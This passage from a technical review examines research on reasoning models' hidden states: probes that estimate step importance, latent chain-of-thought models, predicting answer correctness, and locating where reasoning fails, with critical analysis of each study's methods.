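*Thought Anchors* (2025) instead samples replacements for a sentence. Both methods need many continuations, hundreds per prompt according to *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026). That paper found that small probes on hidden states can predict a sentence's importance with much less compute. This doesn't show, as the paper concludes, that importance is a property of the model's computation, because probes can also read many properties of the text from hidden states.

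*Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that steps with a large effect are relatively rare. Models trained to identify these steps from the text did reasonably well in incorrect solutions but poorly in correct ones. Two sentences in which a model decides to check its work can look alike even though only one changes the outcome.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, define a step's importance by the effect of removing it. They took correct solutions to competition problems from five reasoning models and deleted steps one at a time. A shortened chain passed if the model answered correctly from it in at least four of five attempts and the chain remained fairly probable given the question. The second condition rules out chains that simply give the answer.

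The order of deletion affects which steps remain. The researchers used the model's gradients to calculate each step's influence on the probabilities of later steps, then ranked the steps by that influence. This left 18% to 31% of the steps, depending on the model and benchmark. With a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the text, 31% to 43% remained. They conclude that important steps can be identified better from the model's internals than from the text. But deletion in random order left 22% to 33%, always within four points of the gradient method, and for one model it did better. Most of the difference between the gradient and Gemini rankings therefore comes from Gemini's poor performance.

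Their probes give stronger evidence. For each step, they averaged the states over its tokens, concatenated the averages from all layers and trained a small network to predict whether the step was removable. The network was at least 80% accurate on a balanced test set, although its input included nothing from later steps. When the model processed the step alone, without the question or the earlier steps, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. Classifiers trained on the text also did worse, including a fine-tuned language model that received the context. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time.

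Two choices made the task easier. The researchers took the labels from the model's own gradients, although they repeated the test with other labels to check for circularity. They also left out steps that their procedure deleted late, which are probably the borderline cases. As for step boundaries, a probe on the last token of a step did worse than the probe that used every token and layer, and so did probes on the first or middle token.

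Both definitions also apply to the whole step. Deleting "3 × 4 = 12" removes both the written digits and their hidden states, so we can't tell from the result which of the two the model was using. The definitions can also miss values that the answer depends on. If we delete step 1 of the pen solution, "12 − 5 = 7" still contains the 12, so step 1 counts as removable. If the model solves the problem on every attempt, $V_k$ is 1 at every step and no step counts as important. The answer depends on the 12 in both cases, but the model can easily produce it again.

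Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning chains off after each sentence and made the model answer at that point. They kept only chains that raised the model's confidence substantially. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, a single sentence usually produced most of the rise, with a jump 4.6 times as large as the next largest. They call this sentence the commitment boundary. It came after 43% to 68% of the chain in GPT-OSS-20B and 13% to 23% in Google's Gemma 4 26B.

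They describe the steps after this boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning the steps have little or no effect on the answer. On problems from AIME 2025, they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they ended the chain at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. The comparison is uneven because only the first condition leaves an intact version of the important reasoning in the text. The later steps do have some effect, since altering half of their numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

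The boundary also depends on how much the model can compute in one run. If it can subtract 5 from 12 without writing anything, it will answer 7 as soon as step 1 is complete, so step 2 will look epiphenomenal even though it is a real part of the solution.

Scalena and colleagues then trained probes on the states at the last tokens of the current sentence and several earlier ones to classify whether the model had no clear answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. On MATH-500, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B detected the final answer exactly at the boundary in 27% of chains and too early in 6%. The probe for Qwen3-14B was exact in only 4%. The end-of-sentence states therefore contain a signal that the model has settled on an answer. This signal is accurate enough to cut a median of 35% to 55% of the chain's tokens, but it rarely identifies the exact sentence that settled the answer.

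### Models that reason in hidden vectors

In all these experiments, the model can still read the steps from the written text. A model with a latent chain of thought feeds a hidden state back in instead of writing a token, so it has no written digits to read, and the hidden state has to hold the step's content.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* studied a small three-layer transformer of this kind. It learned from a version of itself that writes out its reasoning, and it has six hidden vectors in which to work before it answers. Its task is to process a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with the rule

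$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the list 3, 4, 5, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, or 16 after subtracting 50.

The intermediate value was readable from all six vectors, but the model did not depend on all of them. The researchers changed $x_2$, which made the intermediate value wrong, and then restored the original states at one position at a time. Restoring the marker just before the vectors brought back the correct answer every time. Restoring the first vector did so in about 80% of cases, the second in about 70%, and the later ones never.

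Restoring one vector leaves the wrong value in the others, which may outweigh it, so a small effect doesn't show that the vector is unused. In a different test, the researchers let the answer position attend to only one vector at a time, and any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth can therefore supply the value. Only the fifth and sixth appear unused in both tests, although the value can be read from them.

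The number of intermediate values the model keeps depends on the length of the task. All the values were readable in tasks with two or three calculations, but only the last one or two were readable in tasks with four or more, up to the longest chain of 31. Giving the model more hidden vectors, up to 20, did not make it keep more values.

The researchers explain this by how much of the list the answer depends on. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 turns 3, 8 and 13 all into 30, so after that step it no longer matters which of them the model had. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge different values like this, so a model often doesn't need the early part of the list. If the modulus is a prime such as 41, no input merges values, and the answer depends on the entire list. With prime moduli, even the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

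Accuracy also fell sharply with prime moduli, so the values may be missing because the model never learned the task. But the researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where they could set how many operations merge values. When none did, the late value also disappeared on long chains. A hidden state that has to carry a step seems to keep what the rest of the calculation needs, as far as the model can manage, rather than every result.

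What hidden steps contain is less clear in a larger model that also writes text. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to enter and leave short blocks of hidden reasoning by writing special boundary tokens. Their best model solved 79.3% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 80.6% for a version that reasoned only in text. It still wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem, so only part of its reasoning took place in the hidden blocks.

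To test whether the blocks mattered, they chose problems the model had solved with the help of a block and interfered with the vector it feeds back.

| Change to the hidden vector | Problems still solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0 |
| Replaced with a random vector of the same length | 90.5 |
| Hidden block skipped | 81.0 |
| Replaced with zeros | 33.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state. The random vector is strong evidence against this, because it contains nothing about the problem, yet the model lost fewer answers with it than without any hidden block. They suggest that a random vector preserves the "local geometry" of the state, but a random direction among thousands of dimensions is almost unrelated to the original, and the two vectors share only their length. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model processes in normal use, which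 could explain the damage it causes even if no content was lost.

The sample may also have been only 21 problems, since all the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/21. In that case, the model answered two fewer problems correctly with the random vector and four fewer when the block was skipped.

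## What end-of-step states show about correctness

When a probe on hidden states predicts that an answer is wrong, researchers often say that the model "knows" it has made a mistake. But such probes are trained to predict at least three different things:

- whether the current step is valid
- whether an answer stated partway through the chain is correct
- whether the final answer will be correct

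### Three targets in one chain

The faulty pen chain ends with the answer 9. The model might also go on and correct itself:

> Step 1: 3 × 4 = 14.
>
> Step 2: 14 − 5 = 9.
>
> Step 3: Wait, 3 × 4 = 12, so the answer is 12 − 5 = 7.

The 9 in step 2 is an intermediate answer, meaning an answer to the whole problem that the model writes before it has finished reasoning. The 14 is only an intermediate result. The labels for the two chains are:

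| | Step valid? | Next stated answer correct? | Final answer correct if the chain stops after step 2? | Final answer correct if it goes on to step 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | no | no (9) | no | yes |
| Step 2 | yes | no (9) | no | yes |
| Step 3 | yes | yes (7) | | yes |

Both chains have the same first two steps, so their hidden states at the ends of those steps are identical. A probe on those states cannot predict which chain will end in 7. At best, it can estimate the continuation value, the probability that the model reaches the correct answer from that point. If the model corrects itself in three out of ten continuations, the ideal score after step 2 is 0.3 for both chains, although step 2 is valid and its answer is wrong.

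The targets can also differ in real chains. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models. In 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K problems, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the model then gave the correct answer. Without inserted errors, this happened in at most 1.9% of cases.

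Checking each step's arithmetic is not enough to predict the final answer either. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a false equation in only 32.9% of a model's wrong first attempts. One of the others multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, with correct arithmetic, though the problem never called for that multiplication. In the pen problem, "12 + 5 = 17" would be a similar error. Whether such a step counts as invalid depends on whether the annotator judges the calculation or the decision to make it. Correct chains can also contain flawed steps, as Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) note in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*.

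### Judging an answer partway through

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied intermediate answers in six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each reasoning chain into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at each paragraph that contained a word such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer from each chunk and compared it with the true answer. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

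In the self-correcting pen chain, the first chunk would be steps 1 and 2, with the answer 9 and the label "wrong". The second would be step 3, with the answer 7 and the label "correct". The method does not label the multiplication in step 1.

The probe was a small network with at most one hidden layer, and it read the top-layer state at the last token of each chunk. In many cases the researchers' search for the best settings chose a purely linear probe. They report AUROCs above 0.7 when the training and test problems came from the same dataset, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems. (One score in their transfer results, for logic puzzles, is actually 0.67.)

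They also measured calibration, which AUROC ignores. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its answers that are correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average score}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a probe gives a group of answers a score of 0.8 and 70% of them are correct, that group has a gap of 0.1. The paper describes the error as below 0.1, which is true of 18 of its 24 combinations of model and dataset. The highest value is 0.14.

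The next table shows how well probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model transferred between datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

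The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, they still ranked answers fairly well, but their scores were no longer reliable as probabilities, which is a problem for any rule that uses a fixed threshold.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on the states at the ends of earlier paragraphs in a chunk, before the model had stated its answer. On MATH, the probes' accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway and 74% near the end, and it peaked at 79%. The steep rise at the start and the second rise at the end suggest two sources of information. The early states may mostly reflect how hard the problem is, while the late ones can also reflect the answer the model is about to give.

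Finally, they used the probe to stop the model early. Stopping at the first answer with a probe score above 0.85 gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full chains, and used about 24% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy did not fall and the model used 19% fewer tokens. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

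They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but do not use this information efficiently. The savings are real, but a fixed number of answers is a weak baseline because it treats easy and hard problems alike. A rule that estimated difficulty from the question alone and stopped sooner on easy problems might achieve some of the same savings.

### Predicting success before the first token

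A probe can predict success even before the model writes anything. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on the state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B would solve a mathematics problem. They balanced the data so that half of the solutions were correct and chance accuracy was 50%. Their text baseline was a classifier trained on BERT's representation of the same text.

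The table gives accuracies in per cent. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, Olympiad competition problems, and Cn-k12 exercises from Chinese schools.

| Model and dataset | Text, before writing | States, before writing | States, halfway | States, 90% written | States, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
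| Llama, Cn-k12 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Predictions from hidden states taken before the model started writing beat the text baseline in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. Waiting until 90% of the solution was written improved the prediction by more than four points in only one case. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model may already have done part of the calculation at the start. But when they interrupted Llama 99% of the way through its Olympiad solutions and asked for the answer, its answer matched the uninterrupted one only 57% of the time, so the models did not seem to have already computed their final answers.

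The probe may only have detected which questions were hard, which would be a simpler explanation. The model always chose the most probable next token, so it gave the same solution every time it saw a given question, and the question alone determined whether it succeeded. If most errors became detectable only as the model made them, the probe's accuracy should have risen more as the solution progressed.

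Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, interpret such probes as measures of difficulty. Their linear probes on prompt states usually predicted success better than question length or word frequencies did. The probes also predicted failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results, so the difficulty they measured was partly specific to the model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, although a non-linear probe still reached 0.76. This is some evidence that when the model reasons for longer, the outcome depends less on the question, or at least is harder to predict from the prompt.

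### The evidence for hidden error awareness

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models detect their own errors internally from the first step, while their text sounds confident.

The researchers prompted nine models to solve problems from MATH-500 in numbered steps and end with "ANSWER:" and the result. They then used linear probes to predict whether the final answer was wrong from the state at the last token of the finished chain. In the pen problem, this would be the state after "ANSWER: 9". They trained each probe on 100 problems and chose the layer by cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. For five models, they also tested the probe on 200 other problems.

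| Model | Problems solved (%) | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, 200 other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35 | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 39 | 0.936 | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65 | 0.762 | |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53 | 0.956 | |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33 | 0.977 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 76 | 0.884 | 0.852 |

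The 0.95 in the paper's abstract is for Qwen2.5 3B. On the same 200 problems, agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.82, and the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. These averages are close, but an AUROC of 0.67 means that the ratings carried some information about correctness.

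In the table, Qwen2.5 72B solved about half as many problems as the 14B version, which is implausible as a measure of its ability. The paper lists a 512-token limit for chains of thought, which may have cut off many solutions and caused them to be counted as wrong. A probe could easily recognize these chains because their last token would be in the middle of the reasoning instead of in an answer. All five models with a cross-validated AUROC above 0.9 solved 53% of the problems or fewer, while three of the other four solved more than 60%.

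Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, shows that a token limit can greatly distort correctness labels. One model's answers to GSM8K problems counted as correct 60.6% of the time with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of its readable answers counted as correct with a limit of 448. Length can also predict correctness without any cut-off. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found that the number of tokens was a competitive baseline for their hidden-state measure, although the measure still worked among chains of similar length.

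A token limit would not directly affect a probe that reads only the first step. For Qwen2.5 3B, Yuan and colleagues report a first-step AUROC of 0.787 on 89 traces, with a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840. On the same traces, a probe of the state at the end of the full chain reached 0.800, and the paper notes that the first-step score is 98% of that. But this full-chain score is much lower than the 0.953 on the larger set. A probe of the last step alone reached 0.754, so these results don't indicate that evidence of an error accumulated along the chain.

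To test whether the text of the first step was equally predictive, the researchers trained a classifier on its word frequencies. The classifier scored 0.590, which was 0.197 lower than the score from the hidden state, and they call this difference the "concealment gap". But the classifier saw only the words of the first step, while the hidden state also had access to the whole question through attention, so the gap may only show that the question helps predict success. Word frequencies also represent mathematics poorly, and Subhnil and colleagues' probe beat a stronger text baseline by only 0.03 to 0.04.

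In one of the paper's examples, the text contains no words of doubt, but anyone who reads the question can see the mistake. A farmer's 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model has to find the total for a week. It correctly calculates 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The probe gave this chain an error score of 0.932, and the model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5.

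### An error or a hard problem?

According to the paper, the signal is present before any error appears in the text. If so, the probe must be predicting failure at that point rather than detecting a mistake already made. But the labels record only whether the final answer was correct, so they don't show how many of the first steps already contained an error. In the faulty pen chain, a high error score after step 1 could reflect the 14, but after a correct first step it would have to reflect something else, such as difficulty.

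Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for separating the two. AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Let $\lambda$ be the share of these pairs in which both solutions are for the same problem. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A predictor that depends only on the question gives both solutions to a problem the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the data contain one solution per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, so the within-problem part disappears. The 0.953 for Qwen2.5 3B comes from such data, so a perfect measure of problem difficulty might have produced it.

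Bulut tested how much this matters by revisiting a result from David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, which predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Bulut used 128 MATH problems with 256 solutions each from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. A similar probe reached an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens when Bulut pooled solutions to different problems. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions for a within-problem test, the same probe scored 0.496 and stayed near chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

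On the pooled data, the share of a problem's other solutions that were correct predicted a solution's success with an AUROC of 0.981, without using anything from the solution itself. The probe's pooled score fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token, apparently because information about the prompt faded from the last-token state. David had also seen a decline and attributed it to easy problems finishing first, but in Bulut's data the decline occurred while the set of solutions stayed the same.

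When Bulut trained a probe to separate successful from failed solutions to the same problem, it was at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. Most of the within-problem signal came from three problems with few failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were much shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had answered without reasoning.

Kirin found a clearer within-problem signal in a version of Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters. The probe read the first 48 tokens of solutions to logic puzzles, using only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. It scored the correct solution above an incorrect one in 74% of 73 pairs. Puzzle difficulty cannot explain this, because both solutions in a pair were to the same puzzle. But the probe may have detected that the model was rushing to an answer. Over a larger set of pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the incorrect solution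 would state its answer first, and 52% of the time otherwise. A word-frequency classifier given the puzzle and the same 48 tokens did equally well. On GSM8K, the probe was right 53% of the time, with an interval that included chance.

Yuan and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both kinds. The table gives the average error scores and the effect size $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column gives the AUROC calculated from $d$, assuming that both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

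| Model | Problems | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | $d$ | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for $d$, which doesn't match the table. For the DeepSeek-R1 model, $d$ was −0.30 on 14 problems and not statistically significant. So in three of the five models, the probe seems to detect something about the individual solution. But the signal is much weaker than the headline score suggests, and it comes from finished chains. The study has no such comparison for the first step, where difficulty remains the more likely explanation.

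### Four attempts at repair

Yuan and colleagues next tried to use the signal to correct mistakes. First, they steered the model by subtracting the probe's error direction $\hat w$ from its hidden states as it wrote:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the state's component along $\hat w$. Larger values reverse the component, and $\alpha = 8$ makes it seven times its original size in the opposite direction. Accuracy for the 3B model was 53% without steering, 55% to 56% with $\alpha$ up to 5, and 47% with $\alpha = 8$. For the 7B model, it was 60% without steering and between 60% and 64% with it.

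These differences are too small to interpret. Even with all 400 MATH-500 problems outside the probe's training set, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Steering along this direction was also likely to fail. The probe was trained on states at the last token of finished chains, but the steering changed states in the middle of the reasoning. Other experiments have also shown that a probe's weights often point in a different direction from the one that affects the model's output.

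In another test, the researchers generated up to 12 solutions per problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. The table gives accuracies in per cent for 12 solutions. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of the solutions was correct.

| Model | Random choice | Lowest error score | Majority vote | Any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

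Choosing among solutions to one problem depends only on the within-problem part of the AUROC. A probe that mainly measures difficulty gives all 12 solutions similar scores, so it should do little better than chance. The result is therefore good evidence for the difficulty explanation. It provides no evidence about whether the model uses the signal, because choosing a finished solution doesn't change any hidden state.

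The third repair was to ask the model to revise its solution. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by three points in both models. Revising only the wrong solutions raised it by one point, from 60% to 61% in the 3B model and from 70% to 71% in the 7B model. Even with perfect error detection, the 3B model corrected only about one in 40 of its wrong answers and the 7B model about one in 30, so the prompt was a poor method of repair and no probe could have made it work.

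Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) report a similar gap between predicting failure and preventing it in *What Am I Missing?* When a probe predicted that a model's unfinished solution would fail, they had the model ask questions about it, usually to a copy of itself. The probe's predictions were reasonably well calibrated, but asking questions was as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one.

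### Patching and the causal claim

Yuan and colleagues describe patching as their strongest causal test. For problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, they took states from a correct solution and blended them into a new run:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}}$$

They also repeated the subtraction of the error direction on these problems.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5 3B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
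|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 33 |
| Full replacement | 35 | 33 |
| Blend, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 52 | 20 |
| Blend, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0 | 7 |
| Subtraction, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 65 | 47 |
| Subtraction, $\alpha = 2$ | 61 | 47 |

The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates correctness but does not produce it.

The blends don't support this conclusion. An equal blend almost eliminated correct answers, but replacing the state completely did much less damage and had no effect on accuracy in the 7B model. If states from correct solutions were harmful, full replacement should have been the worst condition. Blending probably did more damage because the average of two states from different texts is unlike anything the model normally processes. In the pen problem, a state from "3 × 4 = 12" might be averaged with one from "4 + 4 + 4 = 12", or with one from a different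 place in the solution. Incoherent output after such a change shows that the model depends on its hidden states, but not which information in them it uses. A useful control would blend in states from another incorrect solution, since equal damage there would mean that correctness was not the cause.

Subtracting the direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which is at odds with the paper's statement that the direction gives no causal control. But this is weak evidence that subtraction helps. All the percentages for this model are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, in which case the gain was two problems, and the steering experiment used the same operation and found a gain of at most four points.

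All four repairs were judged by accuracy, but a model could use an error signal without becoming more accurate. The signal might make it write "Wait", check a calculation or state a lower confidence. The thermometer comparison leaves open whether any later computation in the model uses the signal. To test this, researchers could add and subtract the error direction and count how often the model responds in these ways, using random directions of the same size as a control. If only the error direction changed the counts, the signal would have a causal effect, even if the model still failed to correct its mistakes.

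Phan and colleagues provide some evidence that a different direction does affect error detection. They averaged the hidden states of correct final answers that followed reasoning with an inserted error, then subtracted the average for correct final answers that followed correct reasoning. Adding the resulting "critique vector" to the models' hidden states improved their ability to identify mistakes, and subtracting it weakened that ability. When the researchers converted the vector into scores for output tokens, the highest-scoring tokens included "wrongly" and "Actually" for one model and "Wait" and "however" for another.

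This vector comes from the final answer, not the end of a reasoning step, and the two groups of answers followed visibly different texts. It may represent a general tendency to object, which would help on tests of error detection even if the model hadn't noticed the particular mistake. Still, the result is evidence against applying "diagnostic, not causal", a finding about one probe's direction, to every internal signal of error.

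## Finding the step where reasoning goes wrong

A probe can predict that a chain will fail without showing which step caused the failure. In one of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested, the error scores of correct and wrong chains were furthest apart at step 1, although the mistake in many of the wrong chains presumably came later. Researchers define the location of the error either as the first invalid step or as the step after which the model can no longer reach the correct answer.

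In the faulty pen chain, the first invalid step is step 1, "3 × 4 = 14". Given the three-in-ten chance of self-correction assumed earlier, the model can still reach the correct answer, 7, after step 2. If it then writes "Step 3: The answer is 9" and never revises an answer it has stated, its chance of answering correctly drops to zero at step 3.

### The first invalid step

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to maths problems from twelve open models for *ProcessBench* and asked experts with doctoral-level training to mark the earliest error in each. They kept a solution only if three experts out of at most five gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30%. They ignored later errors because it is debatable whether a step such as "14 − 5 = 9" is valid when it builds on an earlier mistake.

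| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without | Correct answers with an invalid step (%) | Errors on which the first three experts agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5 | 66.7 |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8 | 59.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2 | 52.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8 | 47.8 |

On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions with a correct answer contain an invalid step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that models that backtrack can also reach a correct answer after an invalid step. The last column shows that even experts who had the reference solution often disagreed at first about where the error was.

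An error may also look harmless until a later step exposes it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that a checker that reads forwards and stops at the first suspicious step will then pick the wrong one. In their tests on arithmetic problems of adjustable depth, a forward checker's score fell from 99.4% on the shallowest to 46.6% on the deepest. The score of their method, which also checks whether each step supports the next, fell from 98.4% to 56.5%.

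### Continuation value and the loss of recovery

Subhnil and colleagues study the second target. Let $s_t$ be the question together with the first $t$ steps, and let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is correct. One can write the continuation value $V_t$ in these terms and estimate it by sampling $K$ continuations and grading their answers:

$$V_t = P(Y = 1 \mid s_t), \qquad \hat V_t = \frac{\text{number of correct continuations}}{K}$$

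*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses the same formula under the name "recoverability". Subhnil and colleagues then define the best reachable value as the highest continuation value at the current step or any later step of the same chain:

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

This value can only stay level or fall as the chain goes on. The model loses recovery at the first step where it is 0.1 or less:

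$$t_{\text{loss}} = \min\{t : V_t^* \le 0.1\}$$

The threshold is slightly higher than 1/16, so a chain with one lucky success in 16 continuations doesn't count as recoverable. With only 8 continuations, one success gives a success rate of 0.125, so the chain does count.

Suppose that a chain has five steps, that step 0 is the bare question, and that a researcher samples 8 continuations from each point.

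| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations out of 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuation value | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The continuation value first reaches its minimum at step 3, so an older rule would place the failure there. But two continuations from step 4 succeed, so the best reachable value at step 3 is still 0.25, and the model loses recovery only at step 5. Among the chains that lost recovery partway, the two rules gave the same step in only 15% for the smaller model that Subhnil and colleagues studied and 13% for the larger one.

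The zero at step 3 can't be exact. The true value at any step is the average of the values after all the next steps the model might write, so a true 0 could not be followed by 0.25. Either the model had a small chance of recovery at step 3 and happened to recover, or the sampling was unlucky. If the true value at step 3 was 0.25, eight independent continuations would all fail with probability $0.75^8$, or about 10%. Taking the maximum over later steps corrects some of these errors.

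The definition gives three types of failure. Subhnil and colleagues applied it to two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 144,000 chains on 35,854 hard maths problems. The table shows how the incorrect chains divide among these types.

| Type of failure | Best reachable value | 4B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0.1 or less from the start | 56 | 53 |
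| Recovery lost partway (the paper's "PIT") | above 0.1 at first, but not to the end | 39 | 38 |
| Near miss | above 0.1 throughout | 5 | 9 |

Only the middle type has a step where the reasoning goes wrong. A capability gap also does not necessarily mean that the model can't recover. The researchers cut off each continuation after 4,096 tokens, while the original chains could run to about 16,000, so a model that needed more tokens to recover would be counted as unable to.

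Other experiments confirm that reasoning can go wrong and still be recoverable. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026), continuing from a point where the model's current answer was wrong led to a correct answer 26.6% of the time for a Qwen3 model and 18.9% for a DeepSeek model. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), new continuations from the last valid segment of failed chains rescued a substantial share of them, but not all. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) sampled 16 continuations from each of ten points in failed chains by Qwen3-4B. In the chains it plots, the success rate was high at the early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low.

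The two targets also tend to lie in different parts of a chain. Many of the first errors in ProcessBench fall within the first four to six steps, whereas the Qwen3 models typically lost the ability to recover 70% to 75% of the way through. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison. It sampled 8 continuations from each step of the ProcessBench solutions and identified the first step from which none succeeded as the error. On problems the sampling model was good at, this step was usually close to the one experts had marked, but it tended to come too late because the model could still repair the error for a while. On problems where the model was weak, the step often came too early because the model failed even from valid steps.

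### Reading the first error from movement

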